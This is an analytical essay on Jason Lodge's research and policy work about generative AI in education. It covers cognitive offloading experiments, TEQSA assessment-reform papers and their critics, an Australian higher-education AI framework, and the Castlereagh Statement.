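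The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those without, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .068). More of them had broken the rules during the first test, which might explain about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody did during the second. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which is respectable for an educational intervention.

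These results weaken Lodge and Loble's claim that unstructured AI use tends towards harmful offloading. The Middlebury students had an ordinary chatbot and no guidance on how to use it, and most of those who used it asked it to explain things. They also learned no less than the others after a week, which is a stricter test than Bastani's.

The experiment does support the distinction between kinds of offloading. Students who had AI do the work for them submitted much better essays than the control group, by 1.5 standard deviations. On a writing test without AI a week later, they did slightly worse than the control group, while students who had used AI mainly for explanations kept a modest lead over it. The performance paradox predicts the first group's results, but that group probably had fewer than ten students, who had chosen to have AI do the work.

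Experiments in which researchers steer students towards a particular use of AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them students learned more when steered away from simply getting answers. In the other two, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT, and students given written advice pasted in questions less often but did no better on exams.

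All the Middlebury students had the same amount of time, whereas students at home may use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users scored just as well. Students who save an hour with AI may therefore learn less simply because they study less.

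The illusion of competence did not appear in this experiment either, as students with AI did not rate their knowledge higher than the others did. After the second test, students with AI estimated that it had raised their score by 3.0 points, close to the measured effect, while students without AI thought it would have added 25.5. Using AI and then taking a test without it may give students a more realistic idea of how much it helps them.

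### Which abilities are at risk, and for whom

Lodge and Loble warn that unstructured AI use risks "cognitive atrophy". Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as working memory and attention. They expect offloading to harm skills, because people acquire and keep these through practice. They cite a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those done without the tool afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

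Basic abilities may be more resilient. Years of brain-training research have shown that practice improves the trained task but hardly changes general ability, so a lack of exercise may not weaken basic abilities much either. Cash and colleagues are cautious about this, because schooling does seem to change basic abilities a little, and nobody yet knows the effect of offloading over decades or in early childhood.

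Lodge and Loble's main argument still holds despite this objection, because it concerns knowledge in long-term memory. By their account, experts do not have better working memories than beginners, so students could fail to develop expertise without any decline in basic ability. The word "atrophy" suggests a broader decline, for which there is little evidence so far.

It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to universities, where Lodge has done most of his research. He and Loble worry most about school students because these students are still building basic knowledge and cannot easily spot an AI's mistakes. First-year university students are often beginners too, and the mechanism should apply to anyone learning something new. But the Middlebury students knew very little about their topics and still benefited. However, they were academically strong, with an average SAT score of 1386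 out of 1600, and may have been unusually good at managing their own study, so the results may not carry over to less prepared students at school or university.

Lodge is also concerned about inequality because students differ in self-regulation. In a University of Technology Sydney announcement, he said that unstructured AI use would "almost certainly" widen existing divides, because students with strong knowledge and metacognition would use it well and others would skip the learning they need. This is plausible, but the evidence does not justify such confidence. Lodge and Loble cite Bastani's experiment to support the claim that the harm falls mainly on novices. Yet Bastani and colleagues found little or no evidence that the effects differed between groups of students, and the spread of exam grades did not change significantly.

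### Proposed remedies

Lodge and Loble's first remedy is to teach students explicitly which tasks to hand to AI, as in Hong's study. They do not propose keeping AI away from students. In Education International's *AI and cognitive offloading*, Loble suggests that students ask AI to challenge their reasoning, explain a mathematical process differently or generate practice problems, and that they check its claims against the original sources.

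Another remedy is to design AI tools that make students do the thinking. A chatbot could play a confused beginner and ask the student to explain the topic, or ask questions that require the student to recall what they have learned. These designs follow from the theory, but Lodge and Loble cite proposals rather than trials for several of them.

They consider it safer to give AI to teachers. In a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that advises human tutors during lessons, more students passed, and those with less experienced or lower-rated tutors benefited most. The tutor can judge the advice, and the student still has to do the work.

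Lodge and Loble also recommend metacognitive prompts, which ask students to pause and assess their understanding. The evidence on these is mixed. Darvishi and colleagues (2024) found that adding prompts to AI help made it no more effective for students giving feedback on one another's work. But Xu and colleagues (2025) found that prompts improved self-regulated learning, and Singh and colleagues (2025) found that prompts led people to explore a topic more deeply when searching with AI.

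Lodge and Loble argue that the successful prompts worked because they were built into the tool and students could not skip them, whereas in Darvishi's study the AI's help overrode the prompts. This makes sense, since the students who most need to stop and think are probably the least likely to do so voluntarily. But the studies also differed in their tasks and what they measured, and deeper exploration during a search does not show that people remember more afterwards. A better test would give two groups the same prompts, let only one group skip them, and test both without AI some weeks later.

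## Assessment reform and AI policy since 2023

The performance paradox is also a problem for markers, because a student can now hand in a good essay without having learned anything. This problem drew Lodge into work on assessment. In a panel discussion transcribed in Studiosity's *Integrity in the Age of AI*, he said he approached assessment with the "lens of putting learning first".

Universities also have a regulatory reason to care, because Australia's higher education standards require students to have demonstrated a course's learning outcomes by the time they complete it. A university's grounds for saying that students have done this are called assurance of learning. These grounds are weak if the university cannot tell whether students or chatbots wrote the essays.

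### The 2023 paper

In August 2023, TEQSA and the University of Technology Sydney brought together experts on AI, assessment and higher education for a two-day forum. *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Howard et al., 2023) presents the forum's conclusions, following consultation with a wider group. Lodge is the first of its four main authors, alongside Sarah Howard of the University of Wollongong, and Margaret Bearman and Phillip Dawson of Deakin University. Fourteen more people contributed, including Cath Ellis and Danny Liu of the University of Sydney. Lodge and Dawson also wrote together about AI and calculators that year.

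The group started from two practical problems. It is hard to design an unsupervised task that students cannot largely hand to AI, and almost impossible to detect reliably whether they have done so. From this they developed two principles. The first is that assessment should prepare students to take part ethically and actively in a society where AI is everywhere. The second is that no single type of task is enough for a trustworthy judgement about a student, so universities should combine several. Five propositions follow, each with invented examples:

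1. Students should use AI in ways that suit their field and examine its role critically. Engineering students might design a robot with AI and document the risks of using it and of not using it.
2. Staff should plan assessment across a whole degree. A physiotherapy student might collect small graded tasks, observed clinical skills and placement reports in a portfolio, and review it regularly with a mentor.
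3. Assessment should cover how students arrived at their work. Physics students might submit their decisions and dead ends along with their results.
4. Students should learn to work with each other and with AI, within clear limits. A group of journalism students might explain which prompts they used and what they did with the output.
5. Universities should secure a few important moments in a degree, because it costs too much to secure every task.

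The third proposition has held up least well. Lodge and colleagues thought AI was less able to simulate judgement and reflection on the working process. Chatbots can now write a convincing diary of drafts and dead ends, so such a record is weak evidence that a student did the work unless a teacher also talks to the student about it.

### Evidence of learning instead of evidence of cheating

In June 2024, TEQSA asked every higher education provider for an action plan on the risk that AI poses to the integrity of its degrees. All of them responded, according to TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies for Australian higher education* (2024).

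The plans were due in July, but redesigning a university's assessment takes years. Lodge (2024) suggested what to do in the meantime in a paper he wrote alone, *The evolving risk to academic integrity posed by generative artificial intelligence*. Its main idea, which he credits to Ellis, is that universities should shift their focus from detecting cheating to detecting whether learning has occurred.

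AI detectors are unreliable. Lodge mentions one that attributed the Bible to ChatGPT. Even a perfect detector would only show whether a student had used AI. It could not distinguish a student who came to understand a difficult idea by asking a chatbot to explain it from one who understood nothing.

Lodge thinks a teacher may learn as much from a 15-minute chat with a student as from an hour or more with the student's written work. He recommends starting reform with final-year assessment, where a university decides whether a student deserves the degree. He sees a place for exams but considers them a poor way to find out whether a future teacher can make good decisions in a classroom.

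Some of Lodge's other suggestions still involve looking for cheating. He wants teachers to know their students well enough to notice when submitted work does not fit what the students say in class, and specialists to investigate misconduct. Looking for cheating is hard to avoid, because work is evidence of a student's learning only if the student did it.

### Three routes to reform

In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) argue that universities have three options for any task: permit AI, design the task so that AI use makes no difference to what the student has to demonstrate, or supervise the student directly. They add that permitting some AI use usually means permitting it for the whole task, since nobody can check where a student stopped using it. This casts doubt on rules that allow AI for brainstorming but forbid it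 for drafting.

After another two-day forum, and with help from dozens of contributors, Lodge wrote the paper with Bearman, Dawson, Helen Gniel, Rowena Harper, Liu, Jan McLean and Lenka Ucnik. They describe three routes that Australian universities were already taking.

| Route | How it works | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole degree | Staff plan assessment as one system, with several supervised points | Follows students' development; needs fewer secure tasks; suits professional degrees | High initial cost; constant coordination; possible resistance from staff; harder for students to choose subjects or transfer |
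| In every subject | Each subject has at least one secure task that students must pass | Quick to introduce; staff keep control of their subjects; easy to show to employers and accreditors | Depends on dozens of separate tasks; heavy workload; may miss abilities that span several subjects |
| A mixture | Staff coordinate assessment in some groups of subjects and secure the rest one by one | Suits large, flexible degrees; allows reform in stages | Can confuse students; may leave gaps; staff need to learn both approaches |

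Lodge and colleagues prefer the first route, which they call the most comprehensive response, and suggest that securing every subject can serve as an interim measure. Their preference rests on expert judgement. They report no trial comparing the routes, and they acknowledge that the first has few successful examples in complex degrees.

A version from June 2026 has the same main text but adds a notice that TEQSA commissioned the paper and that its advice is not meant to be prescriptive. The 2023 paper included a similar notice. A university could easily mistake its regulator's list of routes for rules, and the notice was more necessary by 2026 because TEQSA was moving from educating universities about AI to regulating how they manage its risks, as Lodge wrote in Future Campus' *From Compass to Map*.

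### One degree under two routes

Suppose a three-year computer science degree has 24 subjects and 200 students in each year group. If the university secures every subject, each coordinator adds at least one task that students must pass. In a programming subject, this might be a 15-minute conversation in which students explain their code. If all 24 subjects did this, staff would spend 1,200 hours talking to each year group over the degree (24 × 200 × ¼ hour). Staff could start next semester without redesigning anything else. But a student could pass all 24 conversations without showing that they can build a large system.

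If the university plans across the whole degree, staff first need to agree on what graduates must be able to do, such as program independently, design a system and defend their decisions. They might then choose four secure points: a practical test with an interview in each of the first two years, and two code reviews during the final project. At half an hour of staff time per student for each point, this takes 400 hours. Students could use AI freely in the remaining tasks, which would mainly be for practice. The code reviews come from an example in the 2023 paper, in which staff make time for them by dropping a first-year exam.

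The 400 hours do not include the meetings needed to plan this, and the savings depend on staff accepting so few checks. Problems may also emerge late. A student who relies on AI from the first week might not find out until the end of the year that they cannot program. A student who transfers from another university in the second year would have missed the first secure point.

Either way, conversations take far more staff time than a supervised exam, which 200 students can sit together.

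### Exams, workload and equity

The main criticism of secure assessment is that in practice it will mean exams. Leon Furze, another co-author of the calculator paper, makes this argument in *Exams Are Not the Answer* (2026). He acknowledges that universities define secure assessment broadly, as work that someone observes or that involves dialogue, but thinks they are still strongly drawn to exams. He mentions that Princeton has replaced its 133-year-old honour code with supervised exams.

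In *The off-ramp*, Miriam Reynoldson objects on grounds of equity to the related "two-lane" approach, rather than to a TEQSA paper. Under this approach, students may use AI in open tasks, and only supervised tasks count as proof of learning. She argues that time pressure and observation disadvantage students with anxiety, dyslexia, ADHD or impaired vision, and that attending in person is harder for students who live far away, work or care for others. Universities can adjust the conditions for individual students, but usually only for those who disclose and prove a disability, which many would rather not do.

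A commenter replied that Reynoldson was attacking a straw man, because a secure task can allow several attempts, feedback and different formats, and the supervisor may be a teacher who supports the student throughout. This is a fair reply to the claim that secure assessment has to be high-stakes, but the commenter declined to discuss accessibility, Reynoldson's main concern. Equity also depends partly on workload, because extra attempts and formats take staff time, and a university that is short of money will be tempted to offer one exam.

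Lodge and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because they are easy and familiar, which could worsen existing inequities. Their best answer is the whole-degree route, because a university that secures fewer assessment moments has the resources to do it well. But this route is the slowest and hardest to set up. A university under pressure from its regulator therefore has good reason to secure every subject first, and exams are the cheapest way to do that.

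Lodge and colleagues say universities should look carefully at degrees that depend entirely on online or unsupervised assessment. *Modality does not equal risk*, an essay on online education, objects that in-person exam centres reduce access for the people online courses are meant to serve. The paper does not resolve this conflict.

TEQSA's *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future*, the third paper in the series, came out in June 2026 and covers abilities such as critical thinking and evaluative judgement. *The missing piece of higher education's AI response*, by one of that paper's co-authors, adds the criticism that the sector took up assessment partly because it was the more manageable problem, and that assuring learning itself is harder. Lodge's own research suggests the same. A secure task can show that a student has not learned to program, but only after the student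 has spent months letting AI do the practice.

### Adoption and influence

The University of Queensland's claim that Lodge's TEQSA work has informed assessment around the world is difficult to verify. Providers responded to TEQSA's request for action plans, but because TEQSA is their regulator, their response doesn't show that the work influenced assessment.

The University of New England has compared its assessment rules with the three routes. By default, its rules match the route that secures every subject, and the university envisages reform across whole degrees as a future step. The comparison shows that the university takes the paper seriously, but not that the paper shaped its rules. Lodge and colleagues drew the routes from what universities were already doing, so many universities are likely to match one of them.

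The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* links the university's open tasks to the first TEQSA principle. Liu works at Sydney and co-wrote the TEQSA papers, so the university's approach and those papers may have influenced each other. Reynoldson reports that the University of Melbourne will require at least half of the assessment in every subject to be secure. That would go well beyond the few secure moments that the 2023 paper recommended.

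*What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education*, from the British think tank HEPI, cites the 2023 paper. The citation is evidence that people outside Australia have read the paper, but not that it has changed practice.

### The framework for AI in higher education

Lodge also led Bower and other colleagues in writing a broader set of guidelines, the *Australian Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, which the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success (ACSES) published in December 2025. The framework concentrates on equity, especially for groups such as students with disabilities, Indigenous students and students from poor or remote areas. In ACSES's *New framework outlines best practice for AI in higher education*, Lodge said that universities should share responsibility for AI innovation instead of competing.

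The framework has seven principles. Under these, Lodge and colleagues want universities to offer alternatives to students who cannot use an AI tool or who object to it on grounds of conscience. They also want students to be able to appeal to a human against decisions that AI has influenced, and Indigenous communities to keep control over how AI systems represent their knowledge. Another principle is that self-regulated learning is the foundation for using AI well.

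The framework concedes that there may be some validity to the argument that generative AI has no place in education, which is unusual for guidance on introducing a technology. It is also entirely advisory. Each principle comes with a list of things universities "should consider", so a university could follow the framework without changing much.

On assessment reform, it mostly refers readers to the TEQSA papers. This leaves a gap, because critics such as Reynoldson think AI policy could do the most harm to disadvantaged students through secure assessment. The TEQSA papers raise this issue, but mainly as a warning.

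### The Castlereagh Statement

The Castlereagh Statement, Lodge's most ambitious policy project, covers schools, vocational training and workplaces as well as universities. It came out of a national summit on AI in education that the University of Sydney hosted in October 2025, with Lodge and Liu among the conveners. The statement had signatories by April 2026. According to notes on its launch webinar in May, *Castlereagh statement on AI in education (Australia)* (2026), more than 80 people from over 30 organisations contributed.

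The Statement has three goals. Australians should agree on what they value in learners and educators and measure it. Learning should form a coherent path from early childhood through working life. And everyone should be able to engage with AI confidently, critically and creatively.

Six principles and a three-stage plan support these goals. According to *The Statement Australia Has Been Owed*, an essay by a signatory, the first stage includes phasing out "detection theatre", and later stages include giving educators time to experiment and recognising abilities acquired outside formal courses. The Statement also endorses desirable difficulties, but recommends using AI to remove unnecessary barriers to learning.

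The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the Statement "a very conservative document" at heart, in which the focus for most people remains on jobs and skills. He also suspects that Australians may not want a committee to redefine their values.

The text is bolder than the first objection suggests. Its signatories concede that some inherited structures may not survive in recognisable form, and they commit to putting learners ahead of institutional tradition if AI advances faster than expected. However, they commit to doing so "under the direction of our governing bodies", which leaves the decision with the institutions. Downes's second objection is harder to answer, because the first goal requires someone to decide what education should value, and people who join a summit on AI and education are not a representative sample of Australians.

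So far the Statement is a green paper, which sets a direction without a detailed plan. At a 2026 workshop described in HERDSA's *The Castlereagh Statement*, Lodge and Edward Palmer of the University of Adelaide presented it as something for others to build on. At the May launch, its supporters planned to meet monthly until October to write a white paper with specific actions.

In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and national AI standards. In *Education is the key ingredient to making ‘AI in Australia’s Interest’ future-ready*, Liu and Lodge (2026) responded that the government had largely overlooked education. They argue that schools and universities date from a time when information and mental work were scarce, and that AI may be making both abundant. They therefore think education should focus more on resilience, curiosity, empathy and learning how to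 learn.

Liu and Lodge complain that schools drill content because tests reward recall, which is in tension with Lodge's other work. Retrieval practice, his main strategy in his own classes, consists of recalling content, and he and Loble argue in their report that expertise depends on knowledge in long-term memory. Liu and Lodge do say that foundational knowledge is still essential, since "you can't think critically about nothing". Their disagreement with schools is thus about balance, but they do not say how much content a school could drop before students knew too little to think critically.

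They also ask whether NAPLAN, Australia's national literacy and numeracy test, could measure resilience and curiosity, though they admit that valuable things are not always easy to measure. These traits would be hard to test because students can learn which answers sound resilient, and schools judged on the results have a reason to teach those answers.
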